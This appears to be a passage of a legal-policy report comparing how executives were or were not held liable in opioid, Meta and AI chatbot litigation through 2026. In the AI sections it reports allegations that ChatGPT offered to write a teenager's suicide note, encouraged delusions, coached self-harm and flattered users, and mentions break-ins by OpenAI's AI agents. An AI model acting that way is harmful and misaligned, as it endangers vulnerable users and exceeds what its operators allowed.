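The oil companies have also sought protection from lawsuits through Congress, as the tobacco companies did in 1997. In 2017 the Climate Leadership Council, whose founding members included Exxon, Shell and BP, proposed a tax of $40 a ton on carbon dioxide in exchange for ending lawsuits over past emissions. The council dropped the legal protection from its plan in 2019, and Congress never passed the tax.

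More recent proposals would require much less of the companies. In June 2025, sixteen Republican attorneys general urged the Justice Department to consider a liability shield for energy companies, modelled on the 2005 law that protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Inside Climate News reported in September 2026, three weeks before the argument in Boulder's case, that Republicans in Congress had introduced bills to protect fossil-fuel companies from climate suits. Congress does not appear to have passed any of them by early December.

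The tobacco companies offered far more in exchange for limits on lawsuits because they were losing control of the litigation, but Congress still refused. The oil companies have paid no damages and have friendlier majorities in Congress, so they have little reason to make a comparable offer. If one of the bills passed, it could also end the cases before most plaintiffs obtained discovery, and the companies' more recent internal papers might never become public.

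## When executives themselves were held liable: opioids and social media, 2007–2026

In May 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal crimes over how the company had sold the drug. Prosecutors had not charged any tobacco chief over smoking, and they have not charged any oil chief over climate change. In January 2020 a judge sentenced the founder of another opioid maker, Insys Therapeutics, to prison. In 2026 Meta lost or settled cases over Facebook and Instagram for more than $40 billion, subject to appeals, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally owes none of it. These outcomes differ mainly because each law required different proof about the executive.

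### Participation, or the power to prevent

Running a company doesn't by itself make a person liable for its wrongs. Prosecutors and plaintiffs usually have to show that the officer personally took part in the wrongful act or directed it. In a fraud case, the officer must have deceived people or had others do it.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is much harsher. Under certain public health laws, above all the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it lets prosecutors win a conviction against an officer who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even if he didn't know about it.

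The U.S. Supreme Court explained the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they still found contaminated food there. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and didn't think he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

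An appeals court overturned Park's conviction because the jury might have convicted him without finding that he had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court restored it, 6–3. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the government needed to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and hadn't done so. An officer can still argue that he was "powerless" to stop a violation. Park had a weak case for having trusted his staff, because most of the people responsible for Baltimore had also been responsible for Philadelphia.

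Burger justified convicting a man over rats he never saw on the ground that the public has a right to expect vigilance from people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. The rule may still seem unfair, but the light penalty makes it easier to accept, since a first offence without intent to deceive is a misdemeanour with at most a year in jail.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine requires a law that makes the company's conduct a crime without proof of intent, and drug makers are subject to one. The doctrine would not have helped prosecutors against the seven tobacco chiefs who testified in 1994, because the FDA had no authority over cigarettes until 2009. It also doesn't cover an oil company's speeches about climate science.

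### Purdue's three executives

Purdue introduced OxyContin, a slow-release opioid, in 1996. Its sales staff told doctors that the drug was less addictive and less likely to be abused than other opioids. Federal prosecutors in western Virginia spent several years collecting internal emails and sales staff's notes from visits to doctors. In 2007 an affiliate, Purdue Frederick, pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding the drug with intent to defraud or mislead.

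The company's president Michael Friedman, top lawyer Howard Udell and former medical director Paul Goldenheim pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding. They admitted to being responsible officers, but not to knowing about the false claims. Together they paid $34.5 million, and the company paid about $600 million. The judge gave each man three years' probation and 400 hours of community service.

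The New York Times reported in 2018 that prosecutors had wanted to bring felony charges against the three executives, but senior Justice Department officials had not supported them. At a felony trial, prosecutors would have had to prove what each man knew, and the perjury inquiry into the tobacco chiefs had failed for lack of such proof. The *Park* doctrine let prosecutors get convictions without proving knowledge, so the convictions did not establish whether the men had lied.

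The government barred the three men from federal health programmes for twelve years, which was probably worse for them than probation because it made them very hard for any drug company to employ. In 2012 an appeals court agreed that the government could exclude them but told it to justify the length of the ban.

Purdue broke the law again after the pleas. In November 2020 it pleaded guilty to three more felonies, covering conduct between 2007 and 2017. It had paid doctors to encourage them to prescribe its opioids, and had misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about its efforts to stop drugs reaching the black market. Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors only in February 2018, when it was facing hundreds of lawsuits.

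Purdue had already replaced the original OxyContin tablet in 2010 with one that was harder to crush and inject. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found that heroin deaths then rose fastest in the states where people had misused OxyContin most. So even this improvement did little to reduce deaths, because many people who were already addicted switched to a more dangerous drug.

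### John Kapoor and Insys

Insys sold Subsys, a fentanyl spray that the FDA approved in 2012 for cancer patients with severe bursts of pain. The company paid doctors to give talks about the drug and expected prescriptions in return. Many of the talks were shams. Its employees also misled insurers about patients' diagnoses so that the insurers would pay for the drug. In May 2019 a Boston jury convicted the company's founder, John Kapoor, and four former colleagues of racketeering conspiracy. The judge sentenced Kapoor to five and a half years in prison.

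The prosecutors argued that executives had personally taken part in the scheme, so they needed witnesses from inside the company. Michael Babich, a former chief executive, and Alec Burlakoff, a former head of sales, pleaded guilty and testified against Kapoor. The jury also saw spreadsheets that compared what Insys paid each doctor with the revenue from that doctor's prescriptions. The tobacco investigators had an inside witness in Jeffrey Wigand, but they never persuaded a chief executive to testify against his superior, and no cigarette company is known to have kept comparable spreadsheets.

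Insys agreed to pay the government $225 million in June 2019 and filed for bankruptcy within days. Its bribery ended, although sales of Subsys had already collapsed. The case shows that an executive can go to prison for how he sold a dangerous product, but it's a poor precedent for the concealment model because Kapoor's crime was bribing doctors, who knew that fentanyl was addictive, and lying to insurers about patients.

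### What the Sacklers paid

The Sackler family owned Purdue and held seats on its board, but prosecutors charged no family member in 2007 or 2020. The family took about $11 billion out of the company in the decade before it filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, though a large part of that went to taxes. Creditors can sometimes recover the money when owners drain a company that faces large debts, so these withdrawals gave Purdue's creditors a claim they could pursue without proving what any Sackler had told a doctor.

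The Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, offered up to $6 billion, but only if the bankruptcy court blocked all civil opioid suits against the family, including suits by people who had rejected the deal. On 27 June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* that bankruptcy law doesn't allow this. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Sacklers wanted the protection of bankruptcy without giving up nearly everything they owned, as people who file for bankruptcy must. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that victims might now receive nothing.

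Purdue's creditors got a somewhat better deal. The Sackler family raised its offer to as much as $6.5 billion over fifteen years, Purdue was to add about $900 million, and creditors who didn't agree kept the right to sue. The plan, which a bankruptcy judge approved in November 2025, ended the family's ownership of Purdue and barred the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States.

The payments are by far the largest that any of these campaigns has obtained from individuals, but the Sacklers admitted no wrongdoing. The deal also came late, when opioid prescribing had been falling for more than a decade and illicit fentanyl was causing most overdose deaths.

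### The leak from Facebook

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. In a 2019 slide, the company's researchers wrote that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on most other subjects, more girls said Instagram helped them than said it hurt.

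That was a reasonable objection to the headlines, because the researchers had asked teenagers for their opinions, which can't establish that Instagram caused anything. But the slide was better evidence of concealment than most of the Exxon papers, because Exxon's scientists had published their main findings and Facebook's researchers had not. Within weeks Facebook paused its plans for an Instagram for children under 13.

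### Why a judge dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg

Hundreds of families sued the large social media companies in federal court, and in 25 of the cases they also sued Zuckerberg personally for concealing the danger. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those claims twice in 2024, under the laws of 13 states.

At a hearing that February, the families' lawyers said that their case against Zuckerberg rested entirely on what he had left out, not on any false statement. This made the case harder to win, because people are generally free to keep quiet unless they have a duty to speak, which usually comes from a business deal or a relationship of trust. The families argued that Zuckerberg had such a duty because he knew more than anyone else about the harm, had told the public part of the truth, and was famous as the voice of Meta.

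The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg’s Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024) rejects all three arguments. None of the families had dealt with Zuckerberg himself. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that basing a duty on fame would create one "for any individual recognizable to the public". But she let the families amend their complaint to argue that he had participated in Meta's own concealment.

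The families' chances looked fair at first. *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL* (Atkins, 2024) reports that in July the judge said many chief executives are hands-off but "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them". The families alleged that he controlled the design of the products, knew about research on their risks and had turned down requests to spend more on children's safety. He had also stopped a ban on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery, although almost two dozen experts favoured it.

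On 7 November the judge ruled that this was not enough. *FTC Take Note* (2024), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, quotes her as saying that treating control as participation would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation". The families alleged concealment, so they had to identify an occasion when Zuckerberg had ordered or approved it. Products Liability Law Reporter's *Court dismisses several direct claims against Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) gives her example of what was missing, an instruction to an employee to suppress a report that Meta was about to disclose.

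The families' most specific allegations against Zuckerberg were about design, such as the decision on filters, but they had sued him only for concealment. A claim that he had personally made the product unsafe might have fitted those allegations better, though it would have faced other obstacles, including the federal law that protects online platforms from suits over what users post. He would have been in far more danger under the *Park* doctrine, because he controls most of Meta's votes and could not plausibly call himself powerless.

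Gonzalez Rogers accepted that discovery might reveal "a more active participation" by Zuckerberg, according to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*. That article describes the plaintiffs as 33 states, but the families brought the claims against Zuckerberg. The suits against Meta continued, so lawyers could still search the company's documents for an order from him.

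ZwillGen predicted that the ruling would make it harder for the Federal Trade Commission to sue executives. But the commission needs to show only that an executive had authority to control the deception and knew of it or was recklessly indifferent to it. A regulator could therefore hold liable a chief executive who knew what his company was telling the public and let it continue, even without evidence that he ordered it, which the families lacked.

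Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors on the company's behalf, seeking $8 billion over Facebook's privacy failures. The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025, and the defendants settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

### The verdicts and the settlement of 2026

All the large results of 2026 were against companies.

| Date in 2026 | Case | Basis | Amount |
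|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico, child safety (jury) | Consumer-protection law | $375 million |
| March | California, one young user (jury) | Negligence and failure to warn | $6 million from Meta and Google |
| 6 August | New Mexico, child safety (judge) | Public nuisance | $567 million |
| 26 August | Nationwide settlement, child safety | Agreement with the states | Nearly $18 billion over ten years |
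| 21 October | New Mexico, Facebook privacy (judge, after a jury verdict) | Consumer-protection law | $25 billion |

The New Mexico jury decided a deception claim, although The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* describes both March verdicts as findings of negligence. The state used internal documents and former employees' testimony to argue that Meta had known of the dangers to children while presenting its services as safe. Jurors found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. New Mexico had also sued Zuckerberg, but he was no longer a defendant by the time of the trial.

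In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in the same case that Meta had created a public nuisance. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that he compared the harm to factory pollution because it spreads to families, schools and hospitals. For five years Meta must limit teenagers' monthly use, restrict adults' contact with minors and stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with children. But he said federal law and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay (KANW, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

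The two awards totaled $942 million, less than six days of profit for Meta at its 2025 rate of about $60 billion a year. WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Meta's share price fell half a percent the next morning and then recovered most of the loss.

The nationwide settlement followed three weeks later, during the trial of a federal suit by 29 states. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, puts the maximum at $17.1 billion, while the figure in most reports is nearly $18 billion. Meta must pay 70 percent regardless, and the rest only if competitors such as YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions, according to WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share*. This condition suits Meta because it would pay the remaining roughly $5 billion only once teenagers could no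 longer avoid its limits by switching to another app.

The settlement limits users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and blocks them between midnight and 6 a.m., though parents can lift both restrictions. Meta must also hide like counts, mute notifications during school hours and let teenagers choose a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida rejects Meta's $18B settlement in federal social media safety lawsuit* adds that autoplay will be off by default, one of the changes that Biedscheid had said he could not order. The deal could include such terms because Meta agreed to them, just as tobacco companies agreed to the terms of the Master Settlement Agreement.

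The deal also bans cosmetic-surgery filters for minors, reversing the decision that the families had attributed to Zuckerberg. It therefore requires Meta to change how it runs its products for teenagers, but it's too early to tell whether they will be better off. Some will give a false age or persuade their parents to lift the limits.

None of the reported terms requires Zuckerberg or any other executive to pay, admit anything or resign, and Meta denies wrongdoing. Common Dreams reported in August that the deal still needed a federal court's approval and that 47 states had joined. Texas seems to have joined soon afterwards, since later reports give the total as 48. New Mexico, which had already won its own case, stayed out. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the money "peanuts" and has since asked a court to order stronger protections for children on Meta's platforms, according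 to Hindustan Times.

New Mexico's $25 billion judgment concerns privacy promises Facebook made before and after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data from about 87 million profiles. Of the cases discussed here, it implicates Zuckerberg most directly. Judge Francis Mathew relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and his former deputy Sheryl Sandberg. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that Facebook kept making its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. The order also quotes an email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

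Unlike the families in California, who relied on what Zuckerberg had left out, New Mexico relied on what he had said. Its claim was against Meta alone, so the state could use his statements as evidence of the company's deception without proving that he was personally liable for it.

The penalty may well shrink on appeal. The jury found almost 43.9 million violations in a state of about 2.1 million people, because on some counts it treated every resident as deceived, whether or not they used Facebook. Meta's lawyers objected that nobody had shown that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. The legal maximum was $219.5 billion, but Mathew set the penalty at about $570 a violation. Interest accrues at 15 percent a year until Meta pays.

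New Mexico's lawyers had asked for more, $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that the shares were up 2 percent after the announcement, on a day when investors were also waiting for the company's quarterly results. If the judgment survives, Zuckerberg will bear roughly $3 billion of the cost because he owns about 13 percent of Meta, not because a court held him liable.

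## Lawsuits and investigations that name AI leaders, 2024–2026

By December 2026 Sam Altman was a defendant in a lawsuit by Florida and in several private lawsuits, but no court is known to have held him or any other AI chief executive liable for harm caused by a chatbot. The families who sued Mark Zuckerberg failed because they could not identify an occasion when he personally ordered Meta to conceal a danger. Florida and the parents of a dead teenager make a more specific accusation against Altman, that he overruled OpenAI's safety staff in 2024 so that the company could release a new version of ChatGPT before a Google launch.

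Critics have tried most of the tobacco tactics on AI leaders, with less result so far.

| Tactic | Use against AI leaders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Altman testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI | No known equivalent of the 1994 tobacco hearing |
| Internal documents | Musk's suit and former employees exposed OpenAI's records | Florida relies on them |
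| Suits by families | Garcia sued Character.AI's founders; the Raines and others sued Altman | Garcia settled; dozens of suits against OpenAI were pending in October |
| Suits by states | Florida sued OpenAI and Altman; eight more states sued OpenAI | No known judgment |
| Criminal investigation | Florida is investigating OpenAI | No known charges |
| Counter-advertising | No known publicly funded campaign like "truth" | None |
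| Pressure through the board | OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023 | He was back within five days |

### Suits by families

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google, the chatbot company Character Technologies, and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both men had worked at Google before founding the company and had since returned there. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after long conversations on the company's Character.AI app with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*.

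Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Rinkerman (2026), in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, explains that she treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about the ideas its characters expressed. Another court had refused to treat the video game *Mortal Kombat* as a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, in a suit by a man hit by a Lyft driver.

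The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them. A Florida court normally can't hear a claim against someone from another state just because his company does business there, unless the company is merely its owners' "alter ego". Garcia alleged that the two men had personally coded much of the model, had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, and had then gone back to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". Conway kept them in the case for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to collect evidence on jurisdiction. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the founders were liable.

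In November 2025, while the suit was pending, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This substantially changed how the company sold its product, though regulators and senators were also pressuring it. Whether the change reduced harm depends partly on which chatbots the teenagers used instead.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the chatbot offered to write his suicide note. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's consent, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help. This resembles the cigarette makers' defence that smokers had assumed the risk, but it is harder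 to use here because Adam was 16 and OpenAI's product wrote half of the conversation. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued, but they work only if the family links the child's account to a parent's.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, Altman is also a defendant in a suit over the killing of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman by her son, whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly encouraged. In another San Francisco case, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) lists him as a defendant alongside four OpenAI entities.

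Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI without naming Altman. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two men killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. She sued eleven OpenAI companies and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, but no executive. Adding Altman might not have helped her, because OpenAI, which investors valued at more than $850 billion, could pay any likely award. Garcia's case had also shown that suing an executive from another state can start a separate dispute over whether the court has jurisdiction over him.

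### Florida's case against Altman

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In his office's *Complaint* (2026), he argues that Altman should be held personally responsible for harm to Floridians and accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life".

| Count | Claim | Against Altman? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices, including weak testing and missing warnings | Yes |
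| II | Unconscionable practices | Yes |
| III | Deceptive practices | Yes |
| IV | Unfair practices, over data from children under 13 | Yes |
| V | Negligence | Yes |
| VI | Gross negligence | Yes |
| VII | Strict liability for defective design | Yes |
| VIII | Strict liability for failure to warn | Yes |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | No |
| X | Public nuisance | Yes |

The first four counts rest on Florida's consumer-protection law. Surprisingly, the state did not accuse Altman of fraud, though its complaint spends some thirty paragraphs on his alleged dishonesty. This is probably because a fraud claim requires a false statement on which the victim relied, and most of the lies it describes were told to OpenAI's directors and his colleagues.

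The most important allegation concerns GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT from May 2024. Florida says OpenAI learned early that year that Google was about to release a new model, and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. According to Florida, this left one week for safety tests that should have taken months, and Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. The Raines had made the same allegation nine months earlier.

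If Florida can prove this, it will have evidence of the kind of personal participation that the families suing Zuckerberg lacked. But the state cites no source for its claim that Altman overruled the staff, only for an employee's complaint that managers planned the launch party before they knew the model was safe. Florida would also have to show that longer testing would have prevented someone's injury. It names five people who used GPT-4o "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine, but Ikner isn't one of them. The flaw that OpenAI has admitted, a tendency to flatter users, came with an update in April 2025, so tests in May 2024 could not have caught it.

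Florida also alleges that Altman misled colleagues about safety on other occasions. In December 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but the directors discovered that it hadn't approved all of them. In 2023 he said that, according to legal advice, a new model needed no safety review, but OpenAI's general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling advanced AI, but the team got 1 or 2 percent.

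The state quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report, which warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes, to show that the company knew about the danger to the public. The report is much weaker evidence of concealment than Brown & Williamson's 1963 memo on nicotine, because OpenAI published it. But few parents read technical reports, and OpenAI's page for parents said that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind". The state can argue, as Exxon's critics did, that disclosing a danger to specialists doesn't excuse reassuring everyone else.

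Much of the evidence about Altman comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than a hundred people. Courts generally do not let a jury rely on what unnamed people told a journalist, so Florida will need documents or testimony from the witnesses themselves. Some of the material concerns Altman's earlier career at a location-tracking start-up and an investment firm, and although it may damage his reputation, it has little to do with whether ChatGPT is safe.

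Florida is seeking damages, court orders and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation from OpenAI. A New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations by Meta. If OpenAI were fined Florida's maximum for the same number, it would owe $750 million, less than a thousandth of its valuation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has said the penalties could reach billions.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the claim about children's data depended on a federal privacy law and that federal law preempted the state's claims. Florida accused OpenAI of trying to delay the case. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in mid-September that the judge had rejected OpenAI's argument. Oil companies had used similar disputes to delay some climate cases for years, but this one delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks.

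According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (2026), Altman used a footnote in the federal filings to reserve a separate defence, that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him. He lives in California, so the state will have to connect his own decisions to Florida. It alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design and safety policies as used there. If the court thinks accepting that argument would make every chief executive answerable in every state, it could dismiss the claims against Altman and leave the rest of the case intact.

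### The attempt to stop OpenAI building new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would restrict OpenAI before any trial. He wanted the company to stop

- developing new models without independent safeguards and approval,
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida,
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent,
- marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate,
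- letting ChatGPT present itself as having human feelings, or even use the first person,
- and using conversational tricks to keep people talking.

WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Five days earlier, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should train a model only if they could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of it. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports Attorney General Uthmeier's reply that Altman could join the state's request if he meant what he said about slowing down. The state also cited break-ins by OpenAI's AI agents that summer.

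The quotations are more useful politically than legally, because calling publicly for limits on all AI companies isn't the same as agreeing to a court order against one of them. The state's argument about the legal test matters more. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argues that the consumer-protection law lets him get an injunction by showing that he will probably win, without separately proving that Floridians would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

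Even on that easier test, the request to stop OpenAI developing models looks too broad. OpenAI builds them in California for customers worldwide, and oil companies have similarly objected to letting a Colorado jury set policy for everyone. The other demands fit Florida's law better because they concern what OpenAI tells and sells to Floridians. An injunction against a company normally also binds officers who know about it, so if OpenAI disobeyed one, Altman could be in contempt of court.

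OpenAI responded that it had already paused the training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the company also offered to work with Florida on industry-wide rules. The court does not appear to have ruled on the attorney general's request by early December.

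### Whether ChatGPT is a product

OpenAI has set out its defence more fully in the suits over the Florida State shooting. On 21 October it asked a federal court to dismiss three of them. According to Field (2026), OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one".

Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because a maker can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. If ChatGPT is a service or a form of speech, plaintiffs have to prove negligence, and OpenAI can also invoke the First Amendment. Joshi answers that OpenAI itself calls ChatGPT a product. *Garcia* supports her claim to the extent that she objects to ChatGPT's design, such as the lack of a system for alerting a human when a user seems to be planning violence. It supports her much less if her real complaint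 is that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busy, because that complaint concerns information, not design.

She has also tried to forestall a defence based on the federal law that protects online platforms from suits over what users post. She argues that ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI is responsible for them in a way that Facebook isn't for a user's post.

The shooting victims had not chosen to use ChatGPT, so OpenAI cannot say that they assumed the risk, as tobacco companies could say of smokers. But it is harder for the victims to hold OpenAI responsible because another person committed the crime, and he could have found much of the same information elsewhere. The plaintiffs revised their complaints, and Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the new versions too.

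Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let the federal government, states and injured people sue developers for careless design or missing warnings. It would leave stronger state laws in place. The bill focuses on companies rather than their executives, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### Eight more states sue the company

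On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others.

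The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception under consumer-protection laws and of creating a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want the profits OpenAI made from young people who came to harm, and limits on models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. It would be hard for a court to tell whether OpenAI had met that condition.

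None of the news reports on the eight suits mentions an executive as a defendant, though Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) names Altman in its headline. The states could still question him under oath and use his statements against the company, as New Mexico used Zuckerberg's, without proving him individually liable.

As in the early tobacco cases, states are bringing similar claims in many courts at once. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that at least six states had earlier hired outside law firms to sue technology companies, much as Mississippi worked with private lawyers against the cigarette makers. A coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, so more states may sue. Responding to the October suits, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users,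 and admitted that "no system is perfect".

### Exit agreements and Musk's lawsuit

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign.

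Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause, but investigators of tobacco executives would have valued this kind of evidence. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. This made it easier for insiders to speak, and several have since criticised OpenAI by name.

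In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They asked for a way to raise concerns without retaliation because existing whistleblower laws mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

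California passed a law in 2025 that bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. It mainly protects safety staff, and it defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The law would probably do little to protect an engineer who found that ChatGPT was encouraging teenagers' suicidal thoughts. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill in May 2025, but it does not appear to have passed.

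Elon Musk has made more of OpenAI's internal record public than any whistleblower. Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyers had Brockman read from his diary. In 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, he had written, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman. In an earlier deposition, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, answered questions about his memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman.

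Few plaintiffs could have paid for as much discovery as Musk's lawsuit involved, and other plaintiffs have benefited from it, as prosecutors once benefited from Minnesota's work against the tobacco companies. Florida quotes the diary, McCauley's testimony and Sutskever's memo. But Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence of broken promises about the nonprofit, not evidence that ChatGPT hurts people. None of the records Florida quotes from his lawsuit shows that OpenAI's managers privately accepted a danger to users that they denied in public.

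McCauley and Sutskever had acted on their concerns in November 2023, when the board fired Altman for not being "candid in his communications". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and nearly all of the staff threatened to follow him. Altman returned as chief executive four days after he was fired, with a mostly new board. Exxon's shareholders defeated its management in 2021, whereas at OpenAI the directors tried to remove the chief executive and those with a financial stake in the company wanted him back.

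### Criminal, federal and Senate inquiries

Florida's criminal investigation began in April 2026, after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that if the chatbot were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Later that month he extended the inquiry to the killing of two University of South Florida students. The suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

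The prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, covering March 2024 to April 2026, and its rules for reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for charts showing its executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. Rinkerman thinks the requests could expose specific individuals as well as the company. An organisation chart would help prosecutors identify who was responsible for a policy, but not what that person knew.

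In September Uthmeier called for a law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which suggests he is unsure existing law is enough. Florida punishes people who help or encourage a crime, but a prosecutor generally has to prove that they intended it to happen. The state has not alleged that Altman knew of Ikner.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested the effects of chatbots on children. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Unlike the families who sued Zuckerberg, the FTC wouldn't have to show that an executive ordered a deception, so its investigation may be the more serious threat to executives.

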